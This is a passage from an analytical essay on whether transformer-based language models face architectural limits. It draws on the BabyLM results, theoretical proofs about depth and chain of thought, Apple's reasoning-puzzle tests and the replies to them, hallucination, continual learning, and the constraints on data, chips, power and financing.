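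The genome therefore can't contain anything like a finished set of connection strengths. It does have room for a general wiring plan, rules for how synapses change, drives that make some experiences rewarding, and a timetable for development. These are all decisions about how a system learns, which Booch's broad definition counts as architecture. On this view, evolution produced the brain's architecture, and the brain is still evidence that a much better design exists.

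But storage space is a poor measure of a head start. A short program can be very hard to find, and one simple rule can specify billions of connections. Foals walk within hours of birth, so genomes can carry working skills as well as learning rules. Researchers still dispute how much of a child's speed in learning language comes from such a head start. The ability to read is some evidence against a large one, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to it. Defenders of the evolution reply can answer that reading relies on older abilities in vision and speech.

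It is also hard to compare the resources behind a brain and a machine consistently. Someone who includes evolution in the brain's total should include the designers' failed experiments in the machine's, and arguably the brains that wrote its training text. Alternatively, if evolution counts as pre-training, a child's learning should be compared with what a model learns after pre-training. A trained model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt.

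Adults also have a head start from their own experience. In the Microsoft Research podcast episode *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), the computer architect Doug Burger retells a story about someone who fixes an uneven step on the basement stairs. The person nearly falls on the first trip down, and by the fourth the new height feels normal. This learning is fast, but it follows years of walking down stairs.

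### Training on a child's supply of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, avoids much of this dispute by training models on about as many words as a child encounters and testing what they learn. Its main track allows at most 100 million words of training text, and a smaller track allows 10 million. In 2024, entries that used more compute did better. The organisers have since limited the total amount of text a model can see during training, including repeats, usually to ten passes through the data.

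*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on a child's supply of text came close to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on a test of grammar. The test checks whether a model gives the correct version of a sentence a higher probability than a faulty one. So a child's supply of text is enough for a transformer to learn a good deal of grammar, and for this one ability, most of the apparent gap between the amounts of data that children and transformers need disappears.

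All the entries also scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The organisers wanted to test models with instructions in a prompt as well, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the attention heads needed for this skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

Charpentier and colleagues say that new training objectives and architectures helped, and they found no strong link between compute and scores in the text-only tracks. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks changed its training objective by hiding the words the model found hardest to predict. It averaged 58.3, compared with 49.1 for a plain GPT-2 and 57.3 for the best of the organisers' other baselines. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the baselines. The strongest baseline, a form of GPT-BERT,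 scored 63.0, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2. GPT-BERT is a modified transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, so its lead over GPT-2 can't be attributed to architecture alone.

The competition also bears on LeCun's argument. In a separate track, entrants could train on captioned pictures as well as text, and none of them beat the baselines. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for dropping the track. The result is only weak evidence that vision doesn't help, because there were few entries, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's view of the world, and the organisers think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

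The 2026 edition ends with a workshop in late October, but papers from it have already appeared. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that ranked first in a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese when it was submitted. The model scored 11 points above the paper's baseline, partly because a large language model had summarised and translated its training text. The result shows that better data can help a lot, but not that a machine can learn as a child does, because the model that prepared the text had itself needed far more words than a child encounters.

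*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives a clearer test of architecture. When transformers are trained on little text, bigger ones eventually memorise it and do worse on new material. An ordinary 16-layer transformer has a separate set of parameters for each layer, while the recursive version applies nearly the same set 16 times, which adds computation without adding much capacity to memorise. Trained on about 10 million words, the recursive version averaged 46.2 over three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. More than 16 repeats lowered the score slightly.

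When trained on 100 million words, the largest recursive model beat an ordinary transformer with three times as many parameters, but it needed much more compute than a smaller recursive model that did not beat the transformer. Gülbahar and colleagues say they want a useful way to apply more compute when text is scarce, not a way to save compute.

### Spending compute instead of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, take that idea further. They ask how much a transformer could learn from a fixed body of text if compute cost nothing. Most of their experiments use 200 million tokens of web text, perhaps 150 million words, which is not far above a child's supply. They changed the training in three stages:

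1. They repeated the text and enlarged the network in the standard way. Past a certain point the loss on new text rose, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.
2. They increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger networks now kept improving, and a fitted curve gave the loss that an infinitely large one would reach.
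3. They trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters did better together than the projected limit for a single network of any size.

| Training method | Best loss on 200 million tokens | Data saved compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
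| Unlimited number of unlimited networks | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The lower two rows are extrapolations. The best combination the team actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, saved a factor of 3.75. At the team's usual setting of 16 passes over the text, training it would have taken about 10²⁰ operations, around 10,000 times what DeepMind's rules recommend for a single pass over 200 million tokens.

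Every network in these experiments was a standard transformer similar to Llama, so the gains came from training method and extra compute. Some of that compute is needed only once. When the team trained a single small network partly on text that eight networks had written together, that network kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

The saving also seems to be a constant factor. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three methods. Halving the avoidable loss would therefore take about 19 times as much text with any of them.

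The paper's largest data saving comes from extra training in mathematics. Eight averaged models that used 4 billion tokens scored 40.6, slightly more than the 39.2 of a model that used 73 billion, which is a 17.5-fold saving. But the larger run kept its original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. Part of the saving therefore comes from the larger run being poorly tuned.

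### What the brain proves

The brain shows that a physical system can learn a language from about 100 million words, plus what its senses and genes supply, using 20 watts. So neither physics nor language itself requires every learner to read trillions of words. This makes it somewhat more likely that present designs are wasteful, as the efficiency reading holds.

The brain doesn't provide a design that anyone can build. The company Numenta has worked since 2005 on understanding the brain and applying the results to AI, and Subutai Ahmad, who works there, told the Microsoft Research podcast that none of the staff had expected this to take so long. The brain also doesn't show that its methods would run efficiently on digital chips, which may be badly suited to them.

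Researchers have so far closed only a little of the gap in data. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold saving covers about 15 percent of a 40,000-fold gap. Apart from changes to the training objective, the methods that reduce the text needed mostly do so by using more compute, whereas Booch expects a sound design to use less.

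## Failures that more scale may not repair

Comparisons with the brain can show at most that present systems are wasteful. To show that the architecture has a ceiling, a critic must identify an ability that language models cannot acquire at any scale and explain why they cannot. The most rigorous explanations come from mathematics.

### What one pass through the network can do

To produce a token, a transformer sends the text through its layers once. Each layer updates all positions at once, so no position can use another's result from that layer.

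Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, turn this into a proof. Suppose a prompt contains these facts and then asks for the profession of John's mother:

- The mother of John is Helen. The mother of Charlotte is Eve.
- Helen is a doctor. Eve is a pilot.

The answer requires function composition, which means applying one function (mother of) and then another (profession of). Attention can use the word "John" in the question to find the sentence about John's mother, because that sentence contains the same name. But it can't pick out "Helen is a doctor", because nothing at the position of "John" yet indicates that Helen matters.

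A single layer could still answer if it brought back a summary of everybody's profession along with the mother's name. Peng and colleagues prove that for a long enough list, the summary doesn't fit. If there are *n* mothers and *n* possible professions, recording who does what takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. A layer with *H* attention heads, each returning *d* numbers of *p* bits and one more for scaling, can carry *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. So the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

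*n* log₂ *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*

A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry about 198,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees errors starting at about 14,400 people. At 20,000 people, it guarantees wrong answers to at least 10 percent of questions about randomly chosen lists.

The proof covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Large models have dozens of layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar bound for one layer of a state-space model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, so the weakness isn't specific to attention.

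Failures on tasks with many dependent steps are harder to fix with more scale. One such task is following five cups while a conjuror swaps them a thousand times. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, but the network has a fixed number of layers in which to work through them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, though the circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that this class excludes both the cups puzzle and the problem of deciding whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets.

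If they are right, no amount of training text would let a transformer of fixed depth follow the cups in one pass for sequences of every length. Extra layers would only increase the length at which it fails. Peng and colleagues add several kinds of logic puzzle to the list, but warn that such results apply only above some unknown size.

### What written steps add, and what they cost

This ceiling applies only to a model that has to answer immediately. When a model writes an intermediate token, the program adds it to the text and runs the network again. The token carries the result of one pass into the next. In the cups puzzle, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

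Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. The table applies their results to a prompt of 1,000 tokens, leaving out constant factors and the extra computation that attention needs over a longer text.

| Written steps for a prompt of *n* tokens | What they add | Steps when *n* = 1,000 | Total compute, relative to reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | Very little | 10 | 1.01 times |
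| About *n* | Following any system with a fixed set of states, such as the cups | 1,000 | 2 times |
| About *n*² | Deciding whether a route exists through one-way streets | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |

If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some fixed power of *n*. So written steps remove the limit for nearly everything people use computers to do. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result, that a network of constant depth can use written steps to solve problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to their length.

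These theorems show that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. Taking many steps also requires a lot of compute. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, and a model has to write its steps one after another, whereas it can read a prompt all at once. Peng and colleagues show that for long chains of lookups, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts would require at least ten times as many steps.

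The remaining objection is about efficiency. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations to record one swap of two cups, while an ordinary program needs only a few. Recurrent networks can do some of this tracking as they read, without writing anything, which is one reason the Allen Institute's team put recurrent layers into its hybrid. A different network could therefore save a lot of compute on sequential work. This supports Booch's complaint about waste, but it is no reason to think that a transformer with room to write can't do the work.

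### Apple's puzzles

Whether trained models in fact use written steps well is a matter for experiment. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known evidence that they don't. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, on four puzzles whose size they could increase one notch at a time:

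- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.
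- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the size at which they failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

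Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, found two serious faults in the design. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at about 10 tokens a move is some 330,000 tokens, five times what the models could write. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, but the test still counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and most of the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. Programs for this famous puzzle are easy to find in textbooks and online, so the models' working programs show that they had learned the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves.

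Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the answer takes only about 5,000 tokens, and suggests that they cut their answers short because they wrongly estimated how much room they had. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs up. They report that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would have left a short list of correct moves. I therefore think Apple's main result holds for these models, though the most dramatic cases do not.

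### A collapse of reasoning, or a build-up of small errors?

Apple's team suggested that the models might have met a fundamental barrier. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, whose models are among those they tested. Their argument runs:

1. At each step of a repetitive task, the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but it does so slightly inaccurately.
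2. The text contains the same few symbols over and over, so the inaccuracies tend to push the same way and add up in proportion to its length, *c*.
3. The model writes a wrong token when the total error passes a threshold.

Accuracy then depends on a noise rate, *r*, and on the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If there are two, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

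If *r* is one in ten thousand, accuracy is almost 100 percent at 30 moves, 63 percent at 100 and 11 percent at 300. Accuracy falls gradually as the number of moves grows, but each extra disk doubles that number, so a graph of accuracy against disks appears to show a sudden drop.

To test this, they gave three models an exact procedure for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and asked for the first *c* moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised answer would not help. Accuracy fell along the predicted curve. The study used 200,000 prompts in all, and the formula also fitted most of its other tasks. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until they made the model follow a fixed method. The fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and the team inferred the attention errors from the answers instead of measuring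 them inside the network.

On this account, the fault is in the network, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than the smaller Flash model. Labelling each digit with its place value let Flash beat Pro's ordinary performance at multiplication, so the way people use the model matters too. *LEAD* (2026) tries a more radical change, giving the model only the current position for each move so that a long history can't cause errors.

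According to the formula, making attention ten times as precise lets a model work ten times as long at the same accuracy. In the Tower of Hanoi, that lets it solve puzzles with about three more disks.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in choosing the right step decays exponentially as the chain of reasoning grows, even when the task involves no search, and that scaling alone won't fix this. But if a better model halves the rate of decay, the usable chain doubles in length. The argument therefore implies a fixed limit on the length of the chain only if the rate stops falling as models improve.

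The newest broad test suggests that newer models can handle harder puzzles before they fail. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of all the puzzles and often reached the fifth or sixth level. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved over 70 percent.

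But progress was uneven. GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest level of Sudoku, and no model solved a harder level.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, arguing that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually instead of collapsing. I don't think that follows. They note that if each step has the same small chance of error, the chance of success falls steeply as solutions get longer, and this would also be true of a person working carefully with a pencil. The strongest models they tested date from late 2025, and developers have released better ones since. The puzzle tests establish that language models are unreliable at long exact procedures without tools, but not that future models will fail at any particular size of puzzle.

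### False statements made with confidence

Critics often call hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, a defect of the architecture. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

A birthday example shows how training leads to this. If the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, the model should keep its loss low by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365, which accurately reflects its lack of information. But sentences that begin "She was born on" nearly always continue with a date, so the model will produce one, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A bigger network wouldn't help, because there is no pattern from which it could work out the answer.

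Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if the training text contained no errors, the objectives developers use would lead a model to generate some. Their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and they also apply it to models that reason or search. So a network with a different architecture trained towards the same objectives would have the same problem.

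An earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala shows that a model can't avoid hallucinating under certain conditions, but it defines hallucination broadly. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the proof defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that the model can't avoid every novel statement, which is not what worries most users.

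Scale should still help in part, because a model that has learned more facts will be wrong less often on a fixed list of questions. But people can always ask about something rarer. Saying "I don't know" would help when the model lacks the answer, and whether it does so depends on how developers train and test it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a model will score higher on average by guessing. Without changing the network, developers could instead deduct three points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure.

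Some hallucinations may have other causes. Peng and colleagues wanted to explain errors about facts that are in the prompt, such as getting the birthday of Chopin's father wrong when the text gives the father's name and date of birth. The network could be at fault for those errors, though their theorem covers only one layer. When a fact is missing from the training text, the errors come from the training objective and from deploying a model with no way to check its answer.

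### No lasting learning after training

A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday usually remembers it on Friday. A language model can use a name that appears earlier in the conversation, but its parameters don't change, so the name is lost when the conversation ends.

More pre-training can't repair a model's inability to learn permanently from a conversation, because pre-training ends before the conversation starts. A larger model may make better use of the text in front of it, and a longer window lets it consult more of that text, but the text still doesn't change the model permanently. Of the three alleged defects, this is the one that scale most clearly doesn't repair.

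The transformer doesn't require parameters to stay fixed after training. Developers choose to fix them, and could keep adjusting them with the method used in training. By the usual rules of thumb, training on a token takes six operations per parameter and reading it takes two, so learning from a conversation would take about three times as much compute as reading it. Storage is a bigger obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so separate copies for 100 million users would need 20 exabytes. Developers can reduce this by training a small set of extra parameters for each user and sharing the rest.

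A harder problem is that new training tends to damage old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Different skills use many of the same parameters, so adjusting them to learn from a new conversation can make the model worse at chemistry. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the damage but takes more compute. Daily updates would also mean that the version in use was never quite the one its developers had tested for safety.

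Parameters stay frozen because of how models are deployed. Catastrophic forgetting is a weakness of the learning method, and storing everything in shared parameters makes it worse. Some systems avoid both problems by keeping notes in a file and putting the relevant ones back into the prompt. This is enough to remember a name, but it is much less like practising a skill until it becomes easy, because the network itself is no better at the task than before. A system that learned safely from use would have a new architecture in Booch's broad sense of the word.

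### Reasoning to the best explanation

Booch's claim about abduction, the step from an observation to its best explanation, is the most ambitious of the three, because he says the architecture makes abduction impossible. According to StationLM's *Oxide and Friends* page, which quotes his podcast interview, Booch says language models can do deduction (working out what must follow from given facts) and induction (generalising from examples), but not abduction. In his earlier dialogue with Marcus, he made a weaker claim, listing abduction with causality and common sense among the hard problems the whole field still faces.

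One can write the task down. Given evidence *e*, find the hypothesis *h* for which

P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*)

is largest, meaning an explanation that is plausible in itself and makes the evidence likely. If there is a procedure that finds good explanations in polynomial time, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem an idealised transformer with enough written steps can carry it out. If no such procedure exists, then every other digital computer faces the same difficulty. Either way, the transformer lacks nothing that a rival program would have. Taken literally, then, "architecturally incapable" is wrong about the network, unless people do abduction by some means that computers can't imitate. Booch rules that out himself, since he has told Marcus that the mind is computable.

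Booch could still be right that training on text doesn't produce the ability to reason abductively. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they learned their patterns from text by people who did. That is a fair account of where the ability comes from, but it doesn't determine how far the ability extends. Suppose an online shop's orders fail only on 29 February. An engineer will guess that some code assumes a 365-day year, and so will a good coding assistant. This is ordinary abduction, and much of debugging consists of it. Booch expects coding assistants to transform software engineering, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they can't reason abductively.

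A better test would use explanations that a model can't have seen before. In July, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduced such a test, called Elenchos, in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*. They did so because they thought the ability to infer hidden causes from observed behaviour was poorly understood. The paper's title suggests that models do this badly. Low scores would show that current models are bad at it, but they would support Booch only if they stayed low as models grew, which a single round of testing can't establish.

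*Position: LLMs can't jump* uses a much harder test, Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he reached with very little observational data. It argues that a language model might prove theorems from Einstein's premises but could not have arrived at the premises. Almost no human could have either, so the argument concerns a limit on the rarest kind of invention, not on abduction in general. As a remedy, the paper proposes a physically consistent model of the world that draws on several senses. This would change what the system learns from and what it is trained to predict, but could leave the transformer in place.

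## Whether data, chips, power and money can keep growing

Models could stop improving because developers run short of text, chips, electricity or money. To outsiders, this would look much like a limit on what transformers can learn, even though the models might have kept improving with more resources. Shortages still matter to the argument about waste, because a wasteful design achieves less than an efficient one with the same limited resources.

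### Text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. In their 2024 revision, they forecast that the largest training sets would be about as big as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers "overtrain" their models. Overtraining means training a small model on extra text to improve it, because small models are cheap to run.

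By DeepMind's formula, a developer with four times as much compute should use roughly twice as much text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the text needed doubles about once a year. A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text would therefore move the date it runs out by only about three years.

A shortage of text would slow progress before stopping it. Suppose a developer trains a network with 100 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the most that any of the hybrid models mentioned earlier used. By the 2022 formula, its loss is 0.14 above the floor, with 0.074 due to the network's limited size and 0.066 due to the limited text. Without new text, a larger network would reduce only the first part, so the loss would level off at about 1.76 however much compute the developer added. Someone who saw only that curve could easily mistake the shortage of text for a flaw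 in the transformer.

The forecast period has now begun. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any have reached the limit. General measures of ability were still rising in September 2026, which suggests any shortage has not yet stopped progress.

Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. A combination of repetition, stronger weight decay and averaging five networks cut the text needed by a factor of 3.75 in the experiments on training with unlimited compute. If the need for text doubles every year, that saving would cover about two years of growth. But the largest of those experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that the saving holds with 20,000 times as much text.

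They can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. A model can turn an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, or explain one proof in five ways. This adds no new facts, but it gives the network more chances to learn those in the original. The first model's mistakes also get into the new text unless something filters them out. Filtering is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can often check the answer.

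Training a model to solve problems depends even less on human writing. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. One problem can yield thousands of attempts, so the scarce inputs become good problems, reliable scoring programs and the compute to produce the attempts. This training can improve a model's algebra but can't teach it what happened in a particular village in 1850, so a shortage of text may hold back some abilities much more than others.

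Villalobos and colleagues also suggest transferring what a model learns in fields with plentiful data to fields with less. Most of these remedies need more compute, which increases demand for chips.

### Chips and power

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency, the delay as information moves through the system, matters because each adjustment to the parameters has to finish before the next begins. More chips let each adjustment draw on more text, but signals still take time to travel between machines.

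The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, yet on the fitted curves it would halve the avoidable loss only a little more than twice. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, the run would also need about 800 trillion tokens, over 20 times the 36 trillion in the example above. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, again found that scaling was likely to continue until 2030, though it would require unprecedented infrastructure. Google DeepMind commissioned the update, which describes its conclusions as the authors' own.

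A single data center can already need a power station of the size Booch complained about. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana had passed it at about 1,037 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. This order could be wrong, since about a fifth of these estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. A site can also run many jobs at once, so a training run may use only part of its power.

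Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Current construction plans imply slower growth. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, so power at the largest site would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Better chips also increase the compute from each megawatt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of the last two years while its compute roughly quadrupled, so its compute per megawatt rose by about a third a year. At that rate of improvement, computing capacity at the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Unless someone soon starts a bigger site, developers who want to keep up the old pace will have to spread training over several sites.

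The main obstacle is the time it takes to secure a large grid connection, permits and construction crews, all of which a developer needs before the first chip can run. The price of electricity matters less because a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI has been able to grow faster because it started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies quadruple their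 compute every year while the world total triples, their share would rise from 20 percent to about 40 percent in two and a half years and pass 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's chip supply.

Memory may limit that industry before processors do. To produce text, a chip must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, and must also store a record of every conversation in progress. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that manufacturers mount beside the processor, has risen from 52 percent of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent now. A shortage would raise that share, but so would putting more memory on each chip. The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory, so it eases a shortage of processors while worsening a shortage of memory.

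### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because, it said, other companies were late delivering capacity. This suggests a shortage of finished data centres more than a shortage of cash.

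Investors are more concerned. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their third-quarter results. Google, Amazon and Meta had all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion in shares.

An optimistic case rests on how Anthropic raised money for its own expansion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Most of the money buys Google's AI chips:

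1. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's payments over five years repay the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips, and the supplier Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt protected by Broadcom's promise. They were also willing to lend $4.5 billion against Anthropic's future alone, but wanted 8.5 percent. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for projects of this size, but he wrote in August, before the share prices fell. Broadcom's promise is also weaker protection than it looks, because Broadcom sells to AI companies, and a slump that ruined Anthropic would probably hurt Broadcom too.

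In the longer term, the limit is spending. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion as a starting point for 2027. After three doublings, annual spending in 2030 would be over $8 trillion, more than the whole $7 trillion plan and nearly 8 percent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI itself sharply accelerated the economy. Without that acceleration, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could keep adding chips without raising their annual spending and could train new models on the chips they already had.

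### What the money buys

Training a model once is only part of what the industry pays for. Leaving out development, a company's bill for computing is roughly

bill = number of tasks × compute per task × price of compute

Total compute can rise because a wasteful architecture uses more compute per task or because a popular product handles more tasks, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

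The number of tasks is enormous. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, a Hebrew report on Alphabet's third-quarter results, says that Google's Gemini has reached a billion users and quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying that Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. That is 46 trillion tokens a day, more than the 36 trillion in the training example above. If the models used an average of 10 billion parameters for each token, Google would do as much arithmetic for its users every three weeks as OpenAI is thought to have done to train GPT-4.

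Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, running models cost OpenAI $1.8 billion.

Anthropic's accounts are newer and more reliable, because the company had to publish them before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out how the company divided the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The filing doesn't list final training runs separately, so the table is based on the assumption that they took a tenth of the research and development share, as at OpenAI.

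| Use of compute | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 7% | About 7% (assumed) |
| Experiments, other research and internal use | 66% | About 60% |
| Paying customers | 26%, including free users | At most 27% |
| Free users | Included above | At most 7% |

Demand therefore explains less of these two companies' bills than a defender of the transformer might hope, though it would explain more if they had more chips. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more than it can supply. To serve them, it bought $5 billion of extra short-term capacity at higher prices than it pays under long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

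Final training runs don't always grow when spending on compute does. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Most of the world's AI chips do work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos, as well as smaller companies' models. If the five use half, devote two thirds of that to research and development, and use a tenth of their research and development compute for final runs, those runs take about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.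 This estimate is rough, and the leading companies' share is rising, but even if the true figure were three times higher, final training runs would take no more than a tenth.

A $7 trillion plan is therefore weak evidence that the architecture is wrong. Most of the money would pay for running models for users and for experiments, and the builders of a rival architecture would need both. But the transformer's popularity doesn't show that it is efficient. A network that did the same work with a tenth of the arithmetic would reduce every cost in the table.

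### Falling prices and a rising bill

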